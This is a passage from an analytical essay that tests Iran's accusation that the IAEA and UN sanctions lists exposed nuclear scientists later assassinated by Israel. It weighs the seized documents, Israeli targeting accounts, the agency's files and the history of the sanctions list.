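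Amano later asked Iran for evidence. In 2015 Seyed Yasser Jebrayeeli, deputy managing director of the semi-official Fars news agency, wrote that this demand had stunned him and enclosed *Fire at Knowledge*, a book Fars had just published. The Tower, which reported the letter, quotes its central allegation that the IAEA's "lax control" and poor classification of member states' data had given Iran's enemies scientists' names and personal details. This charge of carelessness is milder than the charge of infiltration or Ahmadinejad's claim that the IAEA had handed over the names. It is also more plausible, since any organisation that shares files among many governments can lose some. But the book, published by the accuser's own news agency, is only as reliable as the documents it reproduces, and the passages of the letter quoted in The Tower do not identify a specific leaked file or victim.

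### The seized Israeli documents

In June 2025 Iran claimed to have documentary proof of its accusations. On 7 June the Tasnim news agency reported that Iranian agents had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli papers. Three days later Fars quoted an intelligence source who said the archive showed that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that Fars also accused the agency of giving Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated.

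Such a document would be strong evidence for the first two premises of Iran's argument, that the agency held a victim's name and that the attacker obtained it. The documents Iranian media published on 12 June were much weaker evidence. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes an apparent letter from 2016 in which Israel's envoy to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz, asked for a meeting with Rafael Grossi, who did not become director general until late 2019. Other pages showed the envoy's emails with an academic about nuclear panel discussions. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, she worried in these emails about sitting on a panel where another speaker might discuss Israel's own nuclear programme. Neither outlet describes a published document in which anyone passes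 on the name of an Iranian scientist.

Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation focused on Iran, doubted that the papers were authentic. Iran had released screenshots, which lack the metadata that would help date a file, and the pages carried numbers in Persian-Arabic script. The Jerusalem Post took the papers largely at face value and still found only routine consultations, and no evidence that Grossi had departed from neutrality. The Post is an Israeli newspaper, so its reading deserves some caution, but the contents it describes match the other accounts.

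The archive was probably at least partly genuine. Grossi said that the material "seems to refer" to the Soreq Nuclear Research Center in Israel, and Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center* called his statement the first acknowledgement of the theft outside Tehran. Iran may therefore hold papers that it has not published, but it would have had good reason to release one that named a murdered scientist. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* describes another large release in September 2025 and mentions no such paper. It reports that the release included personal photographs of Grossi and claimed to identify 189 Israeli nuclear and military experts. Iran published these names even though it had told Amano in 2011 that publishing scientists' names made them targets.

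In two public replies, Grossi addressed related accusations but not the alleged transfer of names. After Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, he told Al Jazeera that it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as a green light for the attack, as The National (2025) reported. In November, according to The Jerusalem Post, he described as lies the accusation that the agency had given Israel information for its strikes on nuclear sites, and pointed out that the sites were well known. This is a good answer about an enrichment plant, which anyone can see in satellite photographs, but it would work less well for a scientist whose weapons role was secret.

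Grossi also made an admission that slightly helps Iran's case. In the same week as the first release, he told reporters that Iran had obtained documents belonging to the agency a few years earlier, "which is bad", according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. If Iran could obtain papers that the IAEA meant to keep from it, Israel or the United States might be able to do the same.

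### The charges made in 2026

Iran continued to accuse the IAEA in 2026, when Israeli and American attacks killed more of its scientists, but mostly over matters other than the exposure of scientists' identities. In September its delegation told the agency's Board that past breaches of confidentiality had exposed sensitive information, which others then used for sabotage at sites under safeguards. Al-Alam's *إيران* (2026), an Iranian state broadcaster's account of the statement, does not mention scientists' names.

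The head of the AEOI, Mohammad Eslami, made his charge against Grossi on 5 November in an interview with the Russian channel RT. Anadolu Agency's *İran* reports that he was responding to President Trump's threat to attack the underground site at Pickaxe Mountain. Ten days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that IAEA reports kept reaching Western media before their official release. In Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), he blames American and European pressure and calls the leaks a structural and intentional flaw. His complaint is the best supported in the series, because the November 2011 report also leaked early. But if the agency is about to publish a report anyway, a leak exposes a person only a few days sooner.

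Iran's leaders do not blame the agency alone. The speaker of parliament said the supreme leader had ordered a shake-up of the intelligence system after incidents in recent years exposed major gaps in the country's security, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*.

### Which victims were in the agency's records?

The first premise of Iran's argument is that the agency's records identified the victim, and this needs to be checked for each person. The November 2011 report is the only public IAEA document that Iran has cited in the accusations above. The table compares the report's text with the attacks, then adds what other sources reveal about the agency's private files.

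| Person | Attack | Named in the report's text? | Did the agency hold the name privately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinpour (disputed), Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari, Rezaeinejad | January 2007 to July 2011 | No, and all died before it appeared | Possible, at least for those who worked on AMAD |
| Abbasi-Davani | Wounded November 2010, killed June 2025 | Yes, as head of the AEOI | Yes, by 2011 at the latest |
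| Ahmadi Roshan | January 2012 | No | Iran says he met inspectors; the agency said it did not know him |
| Fakhrizadeh | November 2020 | Yes, with his posts and place of work | Yes |
| Hashemitabar | June 2025 | No | Yes, according to a 2011 press report |
| Seddighi Saber | June 2025 | No | Yes, according to a 2012 press report |
| The other eight on Israel's list | June 2025 | No, though its descriptions could lead to some of them | Unknown |
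| The five killed in 2026 | February and March 2026 | No | Unknown |

Only two of these people died after the agency had named them in the report, and neither case gives Iran's accusation much support. Fakhrizadeh lived for nine years after publication. Soltanieh himself said that the names in the annex were also on American and European sanctions lists, and Fakhrizadeh's was the only Iranian scientist's name in its text. Only his move to the Modjeh site might have been new to some readers, and that information was long out of date by 2020. Abbasi-Davani had already survived one attack when the report was published, and the report attributes no weapons work to him.

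The descriptions without names may have exposed more people than the names did. Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, both on Israel's list of June 2025, belonged to the nuclear engineering faculty at Shahid Beheshti and had written two publications on neutron transport with Shahriari. Both men fit the agency's account of research groups there. A footnote also mentions an explosives research centre known as Metfaz, which Saeed Borji reportedly headed. Borji and Akbar Motalebizadeh, also on the list, had published a paper in 2009 on making nanodiamonds with explosives, so a reader who followed up the passage on Danilenko could have come across them. No public evidence suggests that Israeli planners used any of these clues. They had 14 years to use better sources, including the AMAD archive they took from Tehran in 2018.

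The agency's private files fit the first premise better. In 2005 the agency learned of a collection of documents, supplied by a member state, that eventually exceeded a thousand pages and included working correspondence from the alleged weapons projects. More than ten states later added material such as records of foreign travel by people they suspected. The agency must therefore have held many names by the time the killings began, quite possibly those of Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari. But most of this information had come from governments, often presumably from their intelligence services, which would have gained nothing by getting back names they had supplied.

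When the IAEA showed Iran some of the documents in 2008, Iran dismissed them as forgeries but confirmed that some of the names of people, places and organisations in them were real. This might have helped a foreign intelligence service that was unsure of its own source. Iran has not shown that its answers reached such a service in usable form, and a confirmed name would not have revealed what the person did.

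Asghar Hashemitabar's case is better evidence for Iran's accusations than anything in the annex. According to an Associated Press report of December 2011, a month after Soltanieh's letter, Iran itself had identified him to the IAEA as someone working in the nuclear programme. The report, cited by the Institute for Science and International Security, described him as head of the defence ministry's detonation group. The leak of his name may have come from IAEA staff, from a diplomat to whom the IAEA had properly given the information, or from another source. The United States sanctioned Hashemitabar in 2019, and Israel killed him in 2025. The news report may have contributed little to either, but it suggests that names given in confidence did not always stay confidential.

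Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber's case is more ambiguous. In April 2012 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, citing intelligence sources, reported that he had helped with a test of a neutron initiator at Parchin and that the IAEA knew who he was. The agency apparently had his name 13 years before he died, but foreign intelligence services had it too and were willing to share it with a reporter.

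### What the dispute has cost inspectors

Iran began withholding its scientists from inspectors before the assassinations started, if Hosseinpour's disputed death is set aside. It made people available for interview after October 2003, when it promised full disclosure. The IAEA reported in 2011 that by August 2008 Iran had stopped engaging substantively with the agency's questions about weapons work. Ali-Mohammadi died 17 months later. Fear of assassination therefore cannot explain why Iran first refused, and a government hiding weapons work would have had other reasons to keep its experts quiet.

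The killings made it easier for Iran to defend its refusals. In June 2010 the Security Council had called on Iran to give the agency prompt access to everyone it asked to interview. After the attacks that November, Iran could reply that anyone who spoke to an inspector might be killed for it, and the agency could not prove otherwise. According to the 2011 press report on Hashemitabar, for example, Iran had acknowledged his role but declared him off limits to questions. He therefore bore whatever risk came from being in the agency's records, and the inspectors learned nothing from him.

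In July 2025, after the twelve-day war, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending all cooperation with the IAEA until Iran had assurances on several points, including the security of its nuclear facilities and scientists. According to *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, the AEOI would have to confirm that the conditions had been met and the Supreme National Security Council would have to approve. The agency could promise to handle names more carefully, but it could not guarantee anyone's safety from the Israeli air force.

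A year after the war, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its enrichment sites, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, although outsiders believed it had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs. Tehran later demanded that the agency condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites before any inspections. The loss of interviews with Iran's scientists also makes the original dispute harder to settle, because the agency has to rely more on information about them from foreign governments, including those that Iran accuses of hunting them.

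## How the attackers found their targets

The killings of June 2025 are the best test of Iran's argument, because Israel acknowledged them and its officials later described the planning to reporters. Their accounts bear on three of the argument's premises: that the attackers obtained an IAEA record, that they did not already have its information from another source, and that it contributed to the attack. Nearly all these officials spoke anonymously, and they had reasons to advertise their technology and to protect informers still in Iran. There is less evidence about the earlier killings, and much of it comes from leaks or from Iranian officials looking for someone to blame.

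### The target list of June 2025

According to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, an Israeli team began reviewing the files of every scientist in Iran's nuclear project known to Israel in late 2024. The team started with a list of 400 and cut it to 100, relying mainly on the archive that Mossad had taken from Tehran in 2018, and then chose whom to recommend for killing. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of 100 that shrank to about a dozen. In PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2025), an Israeli commander also mentions roughly 100 scientists, but the two reporting teams worked together, so this is not independent confirmation.

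Accounts of the timing differ. The Times of Israel's *Operation Narnia*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports that Israel marked ten of the scientists for death in November 2024. To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off* reports that 120 intelligence and air force officials met that month to choose more than 250 targets, including missile launchers and nuclear sites. The New York Times reports that the review of scientists' files continued until June, which is consistent with the November date if the list was provisional. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts sorted the scientists into four levels of priority.

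On this evidence, the archive helped mainly to narrow the original 400 names to about a dozen. That was the dangerous step, since most of the 400 survived, and Iran's own documents are the only ones officials have mentioned in connection with it. An inspector's record could most easily have contributed to the original set of names, but nobody has publicly explained where those came from.

The table lists the eleven men Israel named, with the evidence the Institute for Science and International Security cites for their weapons work. It leaves out sanctions listings, though several of the men were also on sanctions lists.

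| Scientist | Speciality relevant to weapons | Evidence of a weapons role |
|---|---|---|
| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Neutron initiators | Archive documents, including minutes from 2003 |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | Diagnostics for explosive tests | Archive minutes, and a photograph of him at a test |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | Chemistry of high explosives | Archive record of a meeting on 30 August 2003 |
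| Saeed Borji | Explosives and metals | Attendance at the same meeting |
| Mansour Asgari | Explosives and detonators | Attendance at a technical committee in 2000 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | Simulation of explosive tests | German press report of 2012, citing intelligence sources |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | Measurement of detonations | Press reports of 2011 and 2012 |
| Ali Bakouei Ketrimi | Detonating explosives at many points at once | Unnamed government sources |
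| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | Calculating a bomb's yield | Unnamed government sources |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | Calculating a bomb's yield | Think-tank report drawing on government sources |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | Calculating a bomb's yield | Think-tank report drawing on government sources |

Seddighi Saber may belong with the men in the archive, since Ynet's *‘Iran’s atomic bomb hope’* reports that the 2018 raid exposed his documents too. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published the evidence for the last four men the day after the first strikes. Before then, someone reading open sources could have learned that these men were university scientists but would have struggled to show that they worked on weapons, so Israel must have had other information about them. It is not known whether the IAEA's files also held their names.

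The targets' skills suggest that Israel was looking for bomb designers. Six of the eleven were experts in explosives or in setting them off, and four in neutron initiators, while only two had done theoretical work on centrifuges. Israeli officials likewise told The New York Times that from 2021 they concentrated on a "weapon group" of scientists who, they believed, met regularly to work on a device to trigger a nuclear explosion. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. If the group did exist, the IAEA was badly placed to identify it, because it had found no credible indications of weapons work after 2009. The agency's older files might have included the names of AMAD veterans, but they could hardly have shown who was meeting in 2021.

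The victims' average age of 60 is also what one would expect if planners picked them from papers written in 2003 or earlier. Israel may also have targeted older scientists because it wanted to destroy the generation whose knowledge the programme depended on, as one expert told Frontline's reporting partners.

### Finding the homes

The planners still had to know where each scientist slept. ProPublica interviewed ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials. It reports that Mossad compiled dossiers on the scientists' habits and whereabouts and mapped the bedrooms in their homes. The agents who watched the apartments were Iranians or citizens of third countries.

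Israel also tracked the phones of people around its targets. Iran had banned many officials in sensitive posts from using smartphones, but the ban did not at first cover their guards, some of whom posted on social media. According to The New York Times, the guards' phones helped Israel target Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani. Iran's supreme leader had ordered large contingents of bodyguards because he feared more assassinations, and the extra guards gave Israel more phones to track.

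Two Iranian officials told the newspaper that the general in charge of protecting senior figures had warned Tehranchi at least a month before the strikes that Israel planned to kill him. Tehranchi was nevertheless at home, on the sixth floor of a Tehran block called the Professors' Complex, when the strikes began at about 3:21 a.m. on 13 June. An Israeli official told Channel 12 that the scientists had thought they were safe at home because earlier attacks had happened elsewhere.

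Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, told PBS Frontline that he knew him as a physicist and a university chancellor. A relative of Rasooli's said the family had not realised Tehranchi was important to the government. Tehranchi's neighbours therefore knew his name, profession and address, but not why anyone would bomb their building. The strike on the building killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Mekhennet and colleagues, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes on scientists.

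ProPublica reports that all eleven men on the list died on 13 June, but this cannot be right, because Seddighi Saber survived until the last hours of the war. According to To Vima, Israel timed the first strikes so that none of the scientists could hide. Israeli forces struck Seddighi Saber's Tehran home on the first day, but he was out, and the missile killed his 17-year-old son. They later killed him at a relative's house about 200 miles away. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 15 civilian deaths in that strike. A resident told them that he had come for his son's mourning ceremony, while Ynet reports that he was hiding at his father-in-law's home.

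His case shows that identifying a target was of little use without an accurate location. A German newspaper had printed his name in 2012, and by June 2025 Israel also had his home address, but it still missed him because he was not there. A family funeral might have made him easier to find, but no one could have predicted the funeral from an inspector's file.

Access and politics explain much of the timing of the attacks. Israel had known about several of these men for well over a decade. Israeli officials told The New York Times that they considered killing the scientists in October 2024 but held back to avoid a clash with the Biden administration. An air force general told Mekhennet and colleagues that plans for the wider campaign became concrete only after Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and the Assad government had fallen in Syria. Identifying the scientists still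 mattered, but Israel had finished most of that work years earlier.

Identifying targets probably matters more when attackers go after lower-ranking staff, as Israel did in 2026. Laboratory workers do not appear in the minutes of leadership meetings, so an attacker would learn more from a staff list about them than about a senior scientist such as Tehranchi. Few of them have bodyguards, so they would probably also be easier to find once identified.

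### Other sources for the earlier killings

Human agents are the best-documented source for the attacks before 2025. ProPublica's interviewees said Mossad trained recruits to ride motorcycles and either shoot scientists at close range or attach bombs to their cars. They said Israelis managed every detail of the operations, often from nearby countries. To kill Fakhrizadeh in 2020, Mossad parked a remote-controlled gun near his weekend house and used facial recognition to direct it. According to IranWire, former Mossad director Yossi Cohen later claimed the agency had been "physically close" to Fakhrizadeh for years. These methods required someone to watch the victim repeatedly.

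Evidence about individual informers is much weaker. In September 2011 the Associated Press obtained an IAEA member state's intelligence report on the killing of Rezaeinejad two months earlier. According to the report, as described in *Iranians Finger Mole In Nuclear Scientist Murders* (Schone and Cole, 2011), the Iranians suspected a particular colleague with links to "unreliable elements" of leaking information about him. This is one government's account of another's suspicion, passed to a reporter by an unknown source, and a hostile intelligence service might have wanted Iranian scientists to distrust one another. If it is accurate, Iran's investigators were looking for the leak in Rezaeinejad's workplace rather than at the IAEA in Vienna. That same week Abbasi-Davani, visiting Vienna, claimed that British intelligence had followed him for six years before assigning Israel to kill him.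 He offered no proof, but by his account the attackers did not need inspection records to find him.

Iran gave a similar explanation for one of the deaths of June 2025. That August it executed Rouzbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist convicted of passing information to Mossad about a colleague killed in the war. The New Arab's *Man executed by Iran for spying for Israel was nuclear scientist* (2025) reports that in an alleged confession he described meeting Mossad in Vienna. The IAEA is also based there, but the reported confession does not connect the agency with the meeting. Vadi had access through his work at a research institute of Iran's atomic energy organisation, and he had written a paper in 2011 with experts who died in the war, according to Iran International's *Iran hangs nuclear scientist over alleged espionage for Israel’s Mossad* (2025).

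Iranian convictions and confessions are poor evidence, however. An Iranian member of parliament said that the intelligence ministry had arrested 53 people in 2012 over the scientists' deaths and compensated them after they were acquitted. Unofficial Iranian accounts can be just as unreliable. In 2021 an unnamed former intelligence official told an Iranian website that the United States had taken two of Fakhrizadeh's scientists out of Iran two weeks before his death. The website withdrew the interview within hours, after a call from a government agency. The same official thought that Abbasi-Davani, whom Israel killed in 2025, was "most likely" working for Israel and the United States and might have staged an earlier attempt on his own life.

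Stolen documents could have given the attackers names before the killings began. The IAEA learned of the "alleged studies" documents from a member state in 2005, about five years before the first undisputed killing. They include technical reports from six engineering groups that were fitting a new payload to a missile. Iran later confirmed some of the names, so at least one foreign government must have had authentic ones before the campaign began. This is good evidence that attackers could have identified scientists without the IAEA, but nobody has shown that Israel used these papers to choose a victim. The 2018 archive came too late to have helped with any of the earlier killings except Fakhrizadeh's.

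Exile groups may not be independent sources, because intelligence services sometimes release information through them. According to ProPublica, Mossad discovered the Natanz enrichment plant in 2000 and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which announced the discovery two years later. An exile group that names a scientist may likewise be repeating what a service has told it. The announcement could still help other adversaries or put pressure on the scientist, even if it told the attacker nothing new.

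Publications would have been an easy way to find people who worked with known targets. Feghhi wrote papers with Majid Shahriari in 2007 and 2008, and Zolfaghari wrote one with him in 2008. Anyone who looked up Shahriari's co-authors after his murder in 2010 would have found Feghhi, Zolfaghari and Minouchehr. But co-authorship on reactor physics does not prove that someone designs bombs, and names in open sources can mislead. When Iranian media listed a Mahdi Zakerian Amiri among the scientists killed in June 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security searched for him and found a specialist in international relations. An Iranian government letter listed a Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old AI specialist, and the Institute could not determine which account was right.

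An Israeli service might have used scientific cooperation to observe its targets in person. Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari both took part in SESAME, a research laboratory in Jordan built around a particle accelerator, whose members include Iran and Israel. Meetings abroad could have helped a service photograph them, judge their characters or approach their colleagues. Their shared involvement in SESAME is the only evidence for this, and it may be a coincidence. Iran chose senior physicists for such work, and attackers were also most likely to target senior physicists, so it is not surprising that two victims had a connection to SESAME.

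### The direction of flow

An intelligence service that gives the IAEA a scientist's name does not need to get that name from the IAEA. The November 2011 report supports this argument well, because each of the twelve parts of its annex's analysis draws at least partly on material from member states. The agency was largely assembling and checking what governments had told it. A member state even supplied the detail in the annex most useful to an attacker, Fakhrizadeh's move to the Modjeh site.

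The argument shows only that the IAEA did not reveal names to intelligence services that already knew them. More than ten states contributed material, and the report does not identify them. If one state supplied a man's name and another state's agents later killed him, the second state could in principle have learned the name through the IAEA.

There was at least one way the scientists' names might have spread. To work out what the redesigned missile was meant to carry, the agency consulted experts from member states other than those that had supplied the information, and it briefed its member states on the result in February 2008. The experts were consulted about a warhead, and nothing in the report suggests that they saw a list of staff. But specialists from other governments did receive one government's intelligence through the agency, and engineering papers often carry their authors'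 names.

A service could also have gained confidence in its own material. The agency met several times with the state that provided the "alleged studies" documents, and asked about its forensic tests and the underlying sources. In its 2011 report, the agency said that information from many independent sources agreed about the individuals and organisations involved. Iran had called the documents forgeries, so that agreement would have reassured a service that was unsure of them.

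The idea that the IAEA confirmed a target is most plausible for the killings of 2010 and 2011, about which least is known. The report came too late for the attacks of those years, so only private confirmation could have helped the attackers, perhaps through the names that Iran acknowledged in 2008. By the time Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, Mossad had the archive, and Iran's own minutes would have been better confirmation about AMAD's leaders than anything the IAEA could offer.

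Some information also came from Iran or the agency. Inspectors interviewed people who had taken part in the work, and Iran told the agency about Hashemitabar, whose name then reached the press. In such cases, the direction in which information flowed does not rule out the agency as a source for the attackers. But there is no public evidence that an attacker obtained the information from the agency and used it. Nobody has published an access log, a defector's account, or a target list that repeats one of the IAEA's mistakes.

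Israeli officials who described the June 2025 operation spoke of the archive, agents and phones, but none mentioned an IAEA record in the published accounts. This is only weak evidence against Iran's claim, since a service with an informer in an international agency would want to protect him. The German report of 2012 allows a small check, because it named two men whose identities the IAEA knew. One was Seddighi Saber. The other, Ali-Reza Mola Heidar, an instrumentation expert, is not among the eleven men on Israel's list. He may have retired or died before 2025, but his absence suggests that Israel was not just working through the names in the agency's files.

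Iran's third premise is probably false for the June 2025 killings, because Israel had other sources for the identities and roles of its targets. For the earlier killings, the premise is doubtful but not disproved. The second premise holds for published reports, which anyone could read, but is unproven for confidential files. The fourth premise is unproven in every case.

### Whether the killings slowed the programme

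Most researchers who have studied the killing of nuclear scientists expect it to delay a weapons programme at best. In *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (2012), Tobey judged the possible gains "modest at best" and wrote that killings might postpone a programme without stopping it. Researchers at Georgia Tech compiled cases going back to the Second World War and reached a similar conclusion, adding that attacks on scientists could make a country want nuclear weapons more. Telangana Today reports figures that seem to come from the same data, in which four countries targeted scientists in nine nuclear programmes, a small number to generalise from. The effect of the killings alone is also hard to isolate, because governments tend to attack scientists in the programmes that worry them most, often while using sabotage or air strikes as well.

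The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that Iran could manage its losses before 2025, but thinks the losses in June 2025 were different. Israel killed many experienced people at once, including six whom the Institute identifies as senior managers at SPND. It also destroyed laboratories and a copy of the nuclear archive kept at the project's headquarters, so successors lost written records and the people who could have explained them. Israel threatened to kill other scientists if they worked on weapons, which may have made the dead harder to replace.

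Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Frontline that the killings had "Zero impact" because the victims were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. This does not address the Institute's concern, which is SPND, a separate military body. It is also not quite true, since Abbasi-Davani once headed the organisation and the Institute describes Feghhi as a deputy head. Tehranchi's brother made the more serious argument that the knowledge survives in other scientists and their students.

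Part of the disagreement depends on what kind of bomb Iran would build. Many of the dead specialised in implosion, which uses precisely timed explosives to squeeze a core of uranium from all sides. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev in 2026 that Iran had enough uranium and knowledge for a simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. She thought a rapid effort could theoretically succeed within one to two years. According to Mekhennet and colleagues, the CIA had assessed before the 2025 war that Iranian researchers were studying a crude device that would take about six months to make but that a missile could not carry. Losing implosion experts would badly hurt a missile warhead programme but would do much less damage to work on a crude bomb.

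Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, estimated after the 2025 war that Iran would need at least one or two years to return to the threshold of a bomb. He also thought the attacks might make Iran keener to build one. His estimate covers the whole war, including the bombing of enrichment plants, so it doesn't measure the effect of the killings alone.

After the second war, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* described an Iranian programme that had lost dozens of scientists and much of its machinery but still had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that international monitors could not account for. Tobey had warned that assassinations would make a covert programme harder to inspect, and without inspections outsiders have little way to judge how well Iran has replaced the dead scientists.

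## Security Council sanctions lists that name scientists

In January 2012 Iran blamed both the Security Council's sanctions list and IAEA interviews for exposing its scientists. The accusation about the list is easier to test because the list is public, so any attacker could have read it. The remaining questions are whether the list contained anything attackers did not already know and whether they targeted the people on it.

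### What a listing does in law

The first Iranian names appeared in an annex to UN Security Council *Resolution 1737*, adopted on 23 December 2006. The resolution obliged every state to freeze listed people's money and property on its territory and to stop its citizens from making funds available to them. A state could release money for food, rent, medicine or a lawyer if it notified the sanctions committee and the committee did not object within five working days. People could be listed without a court finding them guilty. They qualified if they were "engaged in, directly associated with or providing support for" Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missile programme, which could cover a bomb designer or the manager of a uranium mine.

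At first, the travel rule required states to tell the committee when a listed person entered or crossed their territory, but not to refuse entry. In March 2008 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1803* required them to turn away the people named in one of its annexes. The Government of Pakistan's *SRO 1892 1 2025* (2025), which puts the current list into Pakistani law, applies asset freezes and travel bans to everyone on it.

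Travel reports could also have exposed people. The United States and Britain sat on the committee, so if a listed physicist flew to a conference, the trip might have been reported to two of the governments that Iran accuses. Such a report would have helped to locate the physicist, which is hard to do from the list alone. However, every attack in the table of victims took place inside Iran, so there is no sign that anyone used the reports to find a target.

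### What a listing prints

The annexes to the early resolutions gave little more than a name and a post. The UN Security Council committee's full list, *The List established and maintained pursuant to Security Council res. 1737 (2006)* (2025), has fields for aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, passport and identity numbers, address and reasons for listing. Many are blank. Of the 43 people listed, 16 have a passport number and only one, a bank chairman, has an address.

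Twenty-two of the 43 people on the list are nuclear scientists or managers of nuclear plants and projects. The list gives a date or year of birth for ten of them, a passport number for six and an address for none. An attacker could use it to identify people and learn something about their roles, but would have to locate them by other means.

The descriptions of roles vary widely in detail. Jafar Mohammadi's entry specifies that he managed the production of valves for centrifuges, while Abbas Rashidi's refers only to "enrichment work at Natanz". Abbasi-Davani's entry links him to the Institute of Applied Physics and describes him as working closely with Fakhrizadeh. Fakhrizadeh's entry records that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview him. This is the clearest case of a sanctions list making an inspection request public, and it showed readers which scientist the inspectors wanted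 to question. No other individual's entry mentions the agency, although the 2006 annex marks two centrifuge companies as "identified in IAEA reports".

Governments copied the names into their own laws and databases. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 423/2007* (2007) reproduces Abbasi-Davani's post and his connection to Fakhrizadeh. Indonesia's financial intelligence unit, PPATK, translated the entries into Indonesian in its *Daftar Pendanaan Proliferasi Senjata Pemusnah Massal*. Copies like these would remain even if the UN deleted an entry.

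### The Iran list from 2006 to 2025

The Council and its committee added people in five batches. The last two columns of the table come from comparing the entries with the attacks described earlier.

| Source of the listing | Date | People added | Nuclear scientists and managers | Of these, later attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Resolution 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
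| Resolution 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Resolution 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions committee | 18 April 2012 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 22 | 2 |

The other 21 people are twelve military officers, seven officials from the missile industry or a bank that served it, and the heads of two defence research institutions. Resolution 1803 listed the most junior people. It added Haleh Bakhtiar, for example, for involvement in producing 99.9 percent pure magnesium. Resolution 1929 added only one person, Javad Rahiqi, who ran the nuclear technology centre at Esfahan.

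After the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council set an end date for the remaining listings. Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani came off the list on 18 October 2023, according to their profiles on Iran Watch. Fakhrizadeh had been dead for almost three years by then. Israel killed Abbasi-Davani 20 months after he was delisted.

Both men returned to the list in September 2025. The resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal contained a procedure for restoring the old sanctions, and they returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (28 September in Europe). A UN note, published by Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency as *UN Reimposes Sanctions on Iran Following Expiration of Resolution 2231 Process*, announced the return of the 43 individuals and 78 organisations listed before 20 July 2015. The procedure restored the whole old list, so nobody had to check whether each person on it was still alive. Sanctions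 committees can remove people who have died. The committee for the separate al-Qaida and Taliban list did so for one person in 2008, according to its annual report, UN Security Council (2008).

The restored entries are also out of date about what the two men did. Fakhrizadeh's does not mention SPND, which he founded. Abbasi-Davani's describes him as a senior defence ministry scientist and leaves out his two years as head of the AEOI, even though the committee amended the entry in December 2014, after he had left that job. An attacker who relied on the list in 2020 or 2025 would have read about posts the men held more than a decade earlier. Some entries have newer details. The one for Hamid-Reza Mohajerani, a production manager at the Esfahan uranium conversion plant, includes the number of a diplomatic passport issued in June 2014.

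### Choosing names with Google

In December 2006 The Washington Post reported how American officials had found names for the first list. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quoted the story on his blog (Lewis 2006, *Your IC At Work*). The State Department had asked the CIA for the names of Iranians involved in a secret weapons programme. The CIA refused, citing its workload and the need to protect its sources and methods. The department then gave the job to a junior diplomat, who used Google. According to three officials, the people with the most hits for searches such as "Iran and nuclear" became the proposed targets.

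The CIA eventually approved a handful of the names. It did not believe that any of the 12 people singled out was directly connected to Iran's most suspicious nuclear activities, which included Project 111, a secret project to design a system that could carry a nuclear warhead.

*How Google Is Helping the U.S. Avoid Those Pesky Pre-war Intelligence Failures* (Bryant, 2006) reports that American, French and British officials were all avoiding names that they could justify only with secret information. The Europeans had drawn up nearly identical lists without Google. Anyone looking for Iranians with publicly documented nuclear jobs would probably have found much the same people.

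Fakhrizadeh was a strange omission, since his name was already public. In February 2006 The Washington Post had reported that American intelligence believed he directed Project 111. In *Googling Laptops of Death* (2006), a national security blog post, emptywheel quoted that article, asked why the search had missed him, and suspected that the evidence against him was weak. Lewis thought that officials had a list of the people they really suspected but named only those against whom they could make a public case. Lewis's explanation fits the CIA's refusal better. It may also explain why the Council, when it listed Fakhrizadeh three months later, gave the refused IAEA interview as part of the reason. The inspectors' request gave governments a ground for listing him that they could publish without revealing a spy or a stolen document.

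The 2006 list must have added little to the exposure of the people it named. A junior diplomat had found them with a search engine, and an intelligence service could have done the same. The Council's endorsement confirmed that they worked in the nuclear programme, but their job titles had already made that clear. An attacker who used the list to find Iran's weapons designers would have identified the wrong people. None of the 12 appears in the table of attacks.

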